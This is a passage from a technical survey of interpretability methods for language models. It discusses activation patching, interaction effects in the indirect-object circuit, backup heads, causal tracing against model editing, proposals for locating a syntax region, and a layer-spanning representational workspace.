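A negative number means the model now gives "John" the higher logit. Let *p* be 1 for the same position and −1 for the other, and let *n* be 1, 0 or −1 for the three columns. Then 2.31*p* + 0.99*n* predicts the table's values with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference. The group therefore carries mainly a position and, more weakly, a name. This comes close to a macro-variable, since two numbers predict the effect of setting four heads' outputs. But the table contains averages, so it doesn't show that all source sentences with the same *p* and *n* have the same effect.

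### Testing the circuit

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by *knocking out* heads, which means replacing a head's output with its average over sentences that contain three unrelated names. This removes information about which name repeats but keeps general information such as grammar. Let *F*(*C*) be the average logit difference when only the heads in *C* work normally, and let *M* be the full model.

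The *faithfulness* test compares *F*(*M*) with *F*(*C*). They differ by 0.46, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. The *completeness* test asks whether the circuit also responds to damage as the model does. For every set *K* of heads in the circuit, the score

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. The *minimality* test asks whether each head matters in at least one setting, possibly after the removal of other heads. Every head passed, although some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

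Completeness matters because the wrong circuit can score higher on faithfulness. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit. But knocking out random sets of heads or whole classes of heads reduced its performance much more than the model's.

The 26-head circuit did well when *K* was a random set or a whole class. Wang and colleagues then built *K* one head at a time, choosing each head to make the mismatch as large as possible, and found sets with mismatches of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes and had no clear interpretation. The classes therefore miss some of the ways heads depend on each other, or the circuit leaves out heads that the model uses.

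### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by knocking out all three name movers at once. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over, an effect called *self-repair*. They selected eight of these heads using a cutoff they describe as arbitrary.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured in more detail how the backup heads take over from the name movers. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backup heads at their outputs from the undamaged run, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the change in these heads accounts for part of the recovery. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

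It is unclear why models repair themselves. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that one attention layer can compensate for the loss of another even in models trained without dropout, so it can't be the whole explanation.

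Layer normalisation could also contribute to the backup heads' increase in importance. It rescales the residual stream before later components read it, so removing one head can amplify the others. Gong and colleagues fixed the scale at its values from the intact model and found that the backup heads retained about 80% of the increase, so rescaling explains only a small part of it.

### Why the effects of heads don't add up

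The first section's cases of A *or* B and A *and* B show why. Suppose a model outputs 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails. Redundant heads are the *or* case, and required heads are the *and* case:

| | A and B redundant | A and B both required |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of knocking out A | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of knocking out B | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the two effects | 0 | 2 |
| Effect of knocking out both | 1 | 1 |
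| Joint effect minus the sum | +1 | −1 |

The last row shows the *cross-interaction* of A and B. It is negative for required heads because testing them separately counts the same success twice. The name movers and their backups resemble the redundant heads. The S-inhibition heads and the heads that supply their signal resemble the required pair, because neither group is much use without the other.

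Three heads have three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction. With 26 heads, there are 67,108,837 possible interactions among two or more heads. Patching all the heads together measures the sum of their individual effects and all these interactions in one experiment. The result is correct for the group, but it doesn't show which heads produced it.

### Interaction effects inside a single patch

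*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that interactions also affect the result of patching a single head. Information from earlier layers and from other heads in the same layer bypasses the head through the residual stream. Later layers combine this information with the head's output non-linearly, so the head's effect can depend on what else the stream contains.

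Their derivation compares four runs. Let *a* be an ordinary IOI prompt and *a*′ the same prompt with three unrelated names. Write *Y*(*r*, *h*) for the logit difference when the model runs on prompt *r* but the head has the output it computes on prompt *h*, and later layers recompute as usual. Then

$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(a, a) - Y(a, a')$$

$$\mathrm{PIE} = Y(a', a) - Y(a', a')$$

The *natural indirect effect*, NIE, is what researchers get when they spoil one head in a good run. It is the indirect effect defined in the first section. The *pure indirect effect*, PIE, is what they get when they restore one head in a bad run. The difference between them is the head's *interaction effect*:

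$$\mathrm{INT} = \mathrm{NIE} - \mathrm{PIE} = Y(a,a) - Y(a,a') - Y(a',a) + Y(a',a')$$

For a redundant head in the example, NIE is 0, PIE is 1 and INT is −1. For a required head, NIE is 1, PIE is 0 and INT is +1. (These signs are the reverse of those for the cross-interaction, which compares two knockouts instead of a knockout and a restoration.)

To see what controls the size of INT, let Ψ(*z*) be the logit difference as a function of the residual stream *z* that the head writes to. Let *z*′ be the stream's value on *a*′. Going from *a*′ to *a* changes the head's output by δ<sub>M</sub> and everything that flows around it by δ<sub>B</sub>. The four runs then correspond to the corners of a parallelogram:

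$$\mathrm{INT} = \Psi(z' + \delta_M + \delta_B) - \Psi(z' + \delta_B) - \Psi(z' + \delta_M) + \Psi(z')$$

Integrating along both sides of the parallelogram gives

$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

where *H̄* is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. These derivatives measure how curved Ψ is. As an example, let the stream be a single number with *z*′ = 0, δ<sub>M</sub> = 1 and δ<sub>B</sub> = 2. If Ψ(*z*) = *z*², the interaction is 9 − 4 − 1 + 0 = 4. If Ψ(*z*) = 3*z*, it is 9 − 6 − 3 + 0 = 0.

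The interaction is therefore zero if the later layers are *affine* (linear plus a constant) across this region, and small if they are nearly affine. For a given curvature, it can grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations. Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved six heads gradually from their clean to their patched outputs and found that INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

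The choice of prompts therefore affects which heads look important. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by NIE and by PIE and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical. The correlation was 0.996 on a grammar task whose prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. On IOI, it was 0.919 when the second prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, it was only 0.15. This may also explain why Vig and colleagues found that the effects of heads were nearly additive, since their prompts differed by only one word.

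Choosing similar prompts doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the two names, none of the four induction heads ranked in the top 26 by NIE. The original and swapped prompts both contain a repeated name, so patching changes less of what these heads contribute. With three unrelated names instead, one of these heads, L5H5 (head 5 in layer 5, counting from 0), ranks second.

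### What happens in the IOI circuit

The measurements on 1,000 pairs of prompts show how far NIE and PIE can diverge:

| Head | Class | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.58 | −2.28 | 0.29 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.09 | −1.56 | −0.47 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 | −0.37 | 0.11 | 4 | 20 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.24 | 1.21 | 133 | 1 |
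| L5H5 | Induction | 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 19 | 2 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 | 0.37 | −1.25 | 144 | 144 |

Standard patching ranks L9H6, a main part of the mechanism, third from last among 144 heads. Ranking by PIE instead moves the name movers up but moves the heads that detect the repeated name down. Eight of the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads fall out of the top 26. Restoring one of these heads in a run with three unrelated names has no effect, because the rest of the mechanism has no repeated name to process.

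These are averages, and for 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of PIE across prompts is larger than the average. A head's score on one prompt is therefore a poor predictor of its score on another.

### Are the classes good mediators?

The strongest evidence for grouping comes from the heads that feed the S-inhibition group. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the cross-interaction of each S-inhibition head with each duplicate token, induction and previous token head. All 36 were negative, as for the two required heads in the example. Wang and colleagues' group patches are consistent with this. Patching the duplicate token and induction heads together from sentences with a different position reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the names but not the position produced less than 8% of that reduction. These heads have a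 consistent role as a class, and patching them as a group can test a claim about what they represent.

The backup name movers look much less like one mediator. Four of the eight resemble ordinary name movers, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of those four have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are working. Knocking out the name movers does change other backup heads. L10H2's effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 switches from harming performance (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). Spirtes's warning about clustered brain regions applies here, because patching the whole class combines heads that hardly change with heads that reverse their role.

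Grouping heads also leaves interactions between the groups. In the same experiments, patching the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The discrepancy comes from the 118 heads outside the circuit. Patching them lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been patched, because they were then pushing the model towards the wrong name. Their cross-interaction with the circuit is therefore −2.52, so their effect has no single value, even with only two groups. As with a single head, a report of a group's effect needs to specify the state of the rest of the model.

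The same problem affects components other than heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied a GPT-2 small circuit that completes phrases like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Patching the layer 1 MLP lowered performance by 0.37 and patching the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.52, but patching both lowered it by 1.11. The two MLPs' functions partly overlap, so testing them separately understates their importance.

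### Searching for groups

Researchers who don't know the classes in advance have to search for them. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 2<sup>144</sup> possible groups, or about 2 × 10<sup>43</sup>, so most researchers score components one at a time and keep the highest scorers. This *greedy* approach fails when heads are redundant. Suppose heads A and B have no effect separately but an effect of 1 together, while head C has an effect of 0.1 and interacts with neither. A greedy search for the best pair picks C first, and adding A or B then changes nothing, so it ends with a joint effect of 0.1 instead of 1.

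A better selection rule doesn't help if it still relies on individual scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for finding circuits. One team replaced greedy selection of connections with integer linear programming, which can find the best combination for given scores, and filtered out unstable connections. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the average gap between its circuits and the full model was 0.02, compared with 0.03 for the strongest baselines and 0.75 for random circuits, where 0 is perfect. The benchmark therefore leaves little room for improvement on this task, and a small gap doesn't show that a circuit includes the backup heads.

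Gong and colleagues reduce the computation needed for the search by starting from a known group of heads. Their method measures each remaining head's effect before and after removing that group, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. The number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of heads. They prove that the change in a head's effect equals the sum of all interactions, of every order, that link it to the removed group.

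With the three name movers as the known group, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the undamaged model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on the amount of damage. After a knockout of the name movers, a circuit without backups had a mismatch with the model of 0.47. Adding the method's top eight heads reduced the mismatch to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for Wang and colleagues' circuit.

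This does not necessarily conflict with the finding that several backup heads barely respond to the loss of the name movers. Gong and colleagues measure changes in the whole output distribution, not just the logit difference, and a head's effect only has to grow more than most others do for the head to rank high. The evidence from other settings is weaker. Across 12 tests of different mechanisms, the method's ranking agreed with measured repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires someone to supply the first group.

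In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) try to search without that advantage, using an idea from the philosophy of causation. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it first. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so removing her throw alone doesn't save the bottle. But her throw does make a difference if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits, because the bottle then survives without her throw. A variable held fixed in this way is called a *witness*.

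In a transformer, a witness is a later component that a researcher holds at its ordinary value so that it can't compensate for a patch. Without witnesses, patching the name movers in the IOI circuit had an effect of 0.14, and patching the backups had an effect of 0.74. When the effects were averaged over different choices of witnesses, the name movers had the larger effect, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

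The search method JuntaLearner gives every head a trainable score that determines how likely the head is to join a group. At each step, it draws several groups, patches all the heads in each group together, and raises the scores of heads whose groups had large effects. The groups shrink during training, for example from 20 heads to 10, 6, 3 and 1 in GPT-2 small. Starting with large groups can reveal joint effects, and shrinking them helps identify the heads responsible. The method produces a ranking of heads, and the top *n* form the circuit of size *n*.

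The experiments covered five tasks on each of three models (GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B). The metrics were faithfulness; *kill*, the share of performance lost by patching the circuit itself; and *net*, which subtracts the average damage to other tasks from kill and so directly measures selectivity. The scores below are averages over circuit sizes, weighted toward small circuits.

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
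|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Gradient approximation of patching | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner barely beats patching one head at a time, which ignores joint effects. The tuned version does better, but it benefits from choosing the best of many runs for each task. Training on shrinking groups improved all three scores on all three models compared with training on single heads, so group effects contain useful information. Holding witnesses fixed corrects the order of the name movers and backups, but it doesn't reliably produce better circuits. Holding all eligible witnesses fixed lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama, and on Qwen3 it raised the net score but lowered the other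 two.

JuntaLearner's practical advantage is its speed on larger models. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, it took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head. On the two smaller models, it was two to eight times slower than patching. The compute it needs doesn't depend on the number of heads. Its output is a ranked list of heads that doesn't sort them into classes, so a researcher who wants a mediator with a definite meaning, like the position carried by the S-inhibition heads, still has to work out which heads belong together.

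## Multi-layer regions for factual recall and syntax

A *region* is a mediator made of components from several layers, which may be neighbouring or scattered. The best-known early example comes from research on how language models recall facts.

### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated which parts of GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, supply the answer "Seattle" to the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". Their method, *causal tracing*, uses three runs of the model.

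1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt and the researchers save every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first layer. The model then usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but set a chosen activation back to its clean value. Everything after that point runs normally.

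The indirect effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. In the previous section's terms, this is a pure indirect effect because the researchers restore part of a corrupted run.

Across 1,000 facts that the model knew, noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at a single point, layer 15 at the last token of the subject, raised it by 8.7 percentage points. Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of individual MLPs and attention blocks to find out which were responsible, but restoring any single one had almost no effect.

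They therefore restored ten neighbouring layers at once. For a window centred on layer *l*, they set the MLP outputs from layer *l* − 4 to layer *l* + 5 to their clean values at one token. The largest average effect, 6.6 points, came from the window centred on layer 17 at the last subject token. For attention, the largest average effect at that token was only 1.6 points. The mediator is a region of ten MLPs, so the peak at layer 17 means that layers 13 to 22 have a large effect together. It doesn't show that layer 17 matters more than the others, or whether the ten contributions add up or depend on each other.

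Another experiment supports the focus on MLPs. Meng and colleagues restored the residual stream at one layer while holding the MLPs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring a low layer then no longer helped, but restoring a higher layer still did. The answer must therefore depend on what the MLPs in between do. Freezing attention in the same way did not produce this difference between low and higher layers.

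The pattern holds on average but has exceptions. For example, when the model names the company behind "Windows Media Player", the decisive token is "Windows" rather than the last word of the name.

### Where tracing points and where editing works

Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs work like a lookup table. The subject's name produces a vector *k*, the key, and the MLP's second weight matrix *W* turns it into a vector *v* that holds facts about the subject. If so, changing *W* should change a fact. Their editing method, ROME, computes a key *k*\* for the Space Needle, searches for a value *v*\* that makes the model answer "Paris", and replaces *W* with

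$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying the new matrix by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*. The matrix *C* records which keys are common in ordinary text, so that the edit disturbs other facts as little as possible. Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as support for their account of where facts are stored.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the link fact by fact. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects. They took 652 facts that the 28-layer model GPT-J knew, edited each one at nine different layers, and scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer:

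$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

The tracing effect did not predict edit success. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

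These figures are limited because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. That left little variation for tracing to predict, and much of what the layer explains may come from the low score at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these conditions, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing also predicted editing success no better when they edited the same five layers they had restored during tracing, so a mismatch in the size of the mediator does not explain its poor predictions.

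Their explanation is that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. An edit at one layer can override information that the model accumulates at others. This fits a conjecture in Meng and colleagues' paper that any of the middle MLPs could hold a given fact equally well. Tracing can correctly identify where information flows in an ordinary run and still be a poor guide to where a researcher can write new information.

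Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, re-examined an earlier method that had picked 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads as the place where the model represents truthfulness. Adding a fixed vector at those heads made the model's answers more truthful, and the same kind of edit at random heads worked much less well. But when Wang and Veitch trained the edits to be as effective as possible, random sets of 16 heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. Of 24 randomly chosen heads edited alone, 5 matched full fine-tuning. The success of a trained edit is therefore weak evidence about location, since training can find an effective edit almost anywhere. Interchange interventions give the researcher less freedom, because they only copy activations that the model produces on another input.

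Work from 2026 mostly confirms that tracing is unreliable for choosing a layer. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work that repeats the result on more models, and uses gradients to choose layers instead. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on how the prompt phrased the fact. A ten-layer band could contain all three, so this is stronger evidence against locating the fact in a single layer than against locating it in a region.

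The correlation between tracing results and editing success across layers also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that generate text by filling in masked words rather than writing from left to right. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. Two other localisation methods agreed with tracing on Dream, so a fault in tracing probably doesn't explain the weak correlation. Editing Dream worked across a wider range of layers than tracing identified.

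Researchers still use tracing to choose a band of layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) edits the six consecutive layers with the largest summed effect, although the peak can move after instruction tuning (from layer 8 to layer 14 in one Qwen3 model). *Circuit-Diff* (2026) chose layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B by tracing and by comparing editing results for eight candidate bands. In a model that handles images and text, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that editing the traced layers was only slightly more reliable than simply editing the last three (95.2% compared with 94.8%).

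A single band of adjacent layers may also be a poor fit for knowledge located in separate groups of layers. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules expressed as formulas, descriptions and specific instances. In GPT-J, formulas and descriptions peaked in layers 2 to 4, and instances peaked in layers 13 to 15. A single band covering both would also include layers 5 to 12, which may have little to do with the rule.

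### The proposed syntax region

Mueller and colleagues suggest using a region to test whether a model relies on one ability when it uses another, such as whether it parses sentences when it answers questions. They expect syntax to involve components in many layers, and propose the following experiment.

1. Measure each component's indirect effect on subject–verb agreement, for instance on whether "The key" leads to "is" or "are".
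2. Treat all components with a high effect as one syntax region.
3. Intervene on the whole region while the model answers questions.
4. See whether its answers get worse.

If performance hardly changes, Mueller and colleagues would take this as a strong hint that the model isn't parsing the questions. It may instead rely on memorised word pairs or on answers that are likely regardless of the question.

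In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for the first two steps. In four models, they trained a single direction for each layer and sentence position so that swapping its value would change the verb from singular to plural or back. The effective directions were at the subject in early layers, at the words after it in middle layers, and at the final position in late layers, so a mediator for agreement as a whole would have to span layers. Directions trained on one language also worked in others, and worked better there than on two controls, one that paired the same sentences with unrelated words as answers and one that used different grammatical constructions. But these directions are separate small mediators, and Boguraev and colleagues did not combine them into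 a region or test them on question answering.

### What a result would show

If the model answers questions much worse after the intervention, the reason may be that the disabled components do other work besides syntax. Most attention heads are polysemantic, so disabling many of them at once could damage the model's memory for names or its ability to read the question at all. Accuracy would then fall even if the model didn't use sentence structure to answer.

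Comparing two kinds of question would help show whether a region is specific to syntax. Answering "The lawyer whom the judge praised left early. Who left early?" requires syntax, while naming Nepal's capital mostly requires recalling a fact. If disabling the region lowered accuracy from 80% to 55% on the first kind and from 80% to 60% on the second (invented numbers), only 5 of the 25 points lost would be specific to questions that need syntax. The two sets should be equally hard for the intact model, since general damage often hurts difficult tasks more. Disabling random regions of the same size, and regions that do equal damage to some unrelated task, would show whether even those 5 points are unusual.

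If accuracy doesn't change, the model may not parse, as Mueller and colleagues suggest, or other components may take over, as the backup heads do in the indirect object circuit. Step 1 would probably leave such backups out of the region. Before drawing a conclusion, a researcher would have to check that the intervention removes syntax, for example by testing whether the model now fails at agreement and other grammatical tasks.

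Agreement also tests only a small part of syntax. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" both have a singular subject and a singular object, so grammatical number doesn't distinguish who bit whom. A model that lost a region carrying only number could become unable to choose between "is" and "are" but still identify who bit whom.

The choice of replacement value matters for the same reason. Patching from "The keys" into "The key" changes little besides number, so it is precise but may leave most of the syntax intact. Setting components to zero or to their average removes more, including information unrelated to syntax. Mueller and colleagues note that this can even lead researchers to select the wrong components in the first step. Disabling a neuron that detects the word "dog" may make "is" less likely after "The dog", even though the neuron has no general role in agreement.

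The experiment would therefore be most informative if the same region affected several grammatical tasks but not unrelated tasks of equal difficulty, and if no other part of the model could take over its function. Without these checks, a null result would be weak evidence that a model doesn't parse sentences.

### Methods for finding regions

The simplest way to build a region is to score each component separately. Other methods choose the group as a whole. Some learn a *binary mask*, a list with a 1 for each component in the group and a 0 for every other component. Because there are too many masks to try them all, these methods let the entries vary between 0 and 1 during training, adjust them by gradient descent, and push each one towards 0 or 1.

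*Subnetwork probing* uses the mask to decide what to keep. It removes the rest of the network and looks for a small remainder that can still do the task. *Desiderata-based component masking* uses the mask to decide what to patch. The researcher supplies a base input *x*, a second input *x*′ and the output *y* that should result, such as "The key", "The keys" and "are". With *μ*<sub>i</sub> as the mask's entry for component *i*, the method in simplified form sets

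$$h_i = \mu_i\, h_i(x') + (1-\mu_i)\, h_i(x)$$

and trains the mask to make *y* likely while selecting as few components as possible.

The two kinds of mask can pick different groups of components from the same network. Suppose again that component C fires if A *or* B is active. A mask that keeps components drops B, because A is enough to make C fire. A mask that patches components has to include both A and B to switch C off. The patching mask is therefore the better choice for a syntax region that a researcher plans to disable, because it is more likely to include backups such as B.

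*Circuit probing*, by Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, starts from a hypothesised variable, such as whether the subject is singular. It learns a mask over weights to find those whose output is similar for inputs with the same value of that variable and different for inputs with different values. The method therefore searches for an abstract variable as well as a location. It then removes the weights it found and checks whether the behaviour that should depend on the variable breaks down.

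*Path patching* changes only chosen connections. A researcher can replace what head A sends to head B while every other component still receives A's ordinary output. This can separate two functions of one head if their results go to different components, which a mask over whole heads can't do. Mueller and colleagues consider it a manual method, and it becomes laborious when a region has many connections.

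Anthropic's 2025 work on *attribution graphs* groups features instead of heads or weights. The researchers replaced a model's MLPs with a trained substitute built from more readable features, then graphed how these features influence each other on a single prompt. Because such graphs can be very large, the researchers merged related features, often from several layers, into *supernodes*. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one supernode held features related to Texas. Replacing it with features related to California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento.

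| Method | Who decides the grouping | How researchers test it |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing | Training, given a labelled task | Run the network with only the selected part |
| Desiderata-based masking | Training, given input pairs and target outputs | Patch the group on new pairs |
| Circuit probing | Training, given a hypothesised variable | Remove the group and check the related behaviour |
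| Path patching | The researcher, guided by earlier patches | Patch only the selected connections |
| Supernodes | The researcher, from the features' apparent meaning and connections | Suppress or replace the group, then check later features and the output |

None of these tests shows that the chosen group is the only one that would pass. Trained masks can differ between training runs, and two researchers can sort the same features into different supernodes. The Texas experiment also tests the group as a whole, so it shows that the supernode carries the state's identity, but not that its features are interchangeable. They would need to be interchangeable for a macro-variable whose value was simply "how much Texas is active".

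### Language units and weight components

The published work closest to the syntax experiment, *The LLM Language Network* by AlKhamissi and colleagues, borrows a method from neuroscience. Neuroscientists locate the brain's language areas by comparing its response to sentences with its response to lists of made-up words. The paper applies this comparison to 18 language models and selects the units that respond most selectively to sentences. Disabling these units severely damaged performance on language tasks, while disabling randomly chosen units did not.

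This design compares the selected units with random units, which is one of the controls that the syntax proposal needs. The comparison makes it unlikely that removing any equally large set of units would do the same damage. But sentences differ from made-up words in meaning and familiarity as well as in grammar, so the selected units form a language region, not specifically a syntax region. Random units may also be less active or less important in general, so a stricter control would use units that matter just as much for some other ability. The main result concerns language tasks, so it doesn't show whether a model relies on the same units when it reasons about a question.

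*Parameter decomposition* tries to find multi-layer mechanisms without a task or a contrast that a person has chosen. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025, splits all of a network's weights *θ* into parts that add up to the original:

$$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_n$$

The method splits a network's weights into parts, each of which can include weights from several layers. Training favours splits in which each part is simple and the network needs only a few parts for each input. To test a split, the researchers run the network with only the parts the method marks as important for an input, and compare the output with the original network's. In the first experiments, on toy networks with known mechanisms, the method recovered those mechanisms, including one that spread across layers. The region proposal lacks this kind of automatic grouping,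 but success on toy networks is only modest evidence that the method would find anything like a syntax region in a language model.

### A workspace that spans layers

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, study a larger mediator in a commercial model, mainly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The name comes from a theory in neuroscience, in which information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when the brain places it in a shared workspace. Gurnee and colleagues looked for representations with a similar role. They started from the matrix

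$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

which describes how a small change to the residual stream at layer *ℓ* and token *t* affects the final layer at that token and later ones, averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts. Combining *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> with the matrix that produces the logits gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the stream along the "Rugby" direction makes the model, on average, more inclined to say "Rugby" now or later.

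The *J-space* is the set of all weighted sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with nonnegative weights. It plays its workspace-like role in a band of layers between the early layers and the last few. Unlike the regions above, it groups representations rather than the components that write them. It spans many layers but accounts for no more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

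In one test, the model silently picked an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. If it was about to say "Soccer", the researchers read the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions in the stream and exchanged them. With *V* holding the two directions and *c* the two amounts, the new activation is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

where *σ* swaps the two entries of *c*. The rest of the activation stays the same. The new item reached the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

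This result partly follows from the method, which selects directions for their effect on what the model says. A comparison with other representations of the same concepts is more informative. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's activations when someone asked it about a concept, subtracted the average for other concepts, and split the resulting vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6% to 7% of the variance. When both parts were scaled to equal size, swapping the J-space part succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

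The remaining 5% could mean that the model has another route to the answer, or that later layers use the remainder to write the concept back into the J-space. To find out, the researchers repeated the swap while holding the relevant J-space amounts at their ordinary values at every layer and token, and the success rate fell to zero. The fixed values play the same role as a witness in the search for attention heads. A syntax experiment could use the same control to check for components that restore what an intervention removes.

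In one workspace experiment relevant to syntax, the model read a passage that called for an adjective as the next word. When the task was to predict that word, the model chose an adjective, but "adjective" did not appear among the top J-space directions. When the task was to name the part of speech, "adjective" appeared among them at three positions in the same passage. The model evidently used the grammatical property in both cases, but represented its name in the J-space only when the task was to report it. Searching for a syntax region only among such nameable concepts would therefore miss the processing that produces grammatical text.

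Gurnee and colleagues report a matching pattern when they suppress the entire J-space. The model still writes fluently and parses its input, but it does worse at more complex internal reasoning. This is close to the comparison that Mueller and colleagues want, because one intervention spares some abilities and damages others. Task difficulty could still explain part of the difference, since complex reasoning may be more fragile under any disturbance. It would be a much less plausible explanation if removing a region damaged grammar but spared multi-step reasoning.

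## A learned subspace as one variable in the equality task

The architecture defines attention heads and layers, but not subspaces. A subspace can be spread across all the neurons in a layer, so researchers usually have to find it by training. Training can find a subspace that controls the output without playing any part in the network's ordinary computation, a problem that whole heads don't have.

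### The task and its algorithm

The hierarchical equality task comes from psychology, where researchers use it to test reasoning about relations. The input is four objects, and the answer is

$$(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)$$

The answer in the equality task is true if both pairs match or if neither does. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. The obvious algorithm computes two variables, whether the first pair matches and whether the second pair matches, and then compares them.

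In the base input (A, A, B, C), the first equality is true and the second is false, so the algorithm answers false. In the source input (D, E, F, F), the first is false and the second is true, so the answer is again false. Replacing only the value of the base's first equality with the value from the source makes both equalities false. Their values now match, so the algorithm answers true. A network that follows the algorithm should also answer true after the matching intervention, although it answers false on each input alone.

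The first equality is also abstract in the sense of the first section. The algorithm treats (A, A) and (B, B) as the same value, although they have nothing in common except that the objects in each pair match.

### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS) to look for such variables. It explains the idea with a tiny network that takes two inputs *p* and *q*, each 0 or 1, and should answer true only if both are 1. The network has two neurons,

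$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q$$

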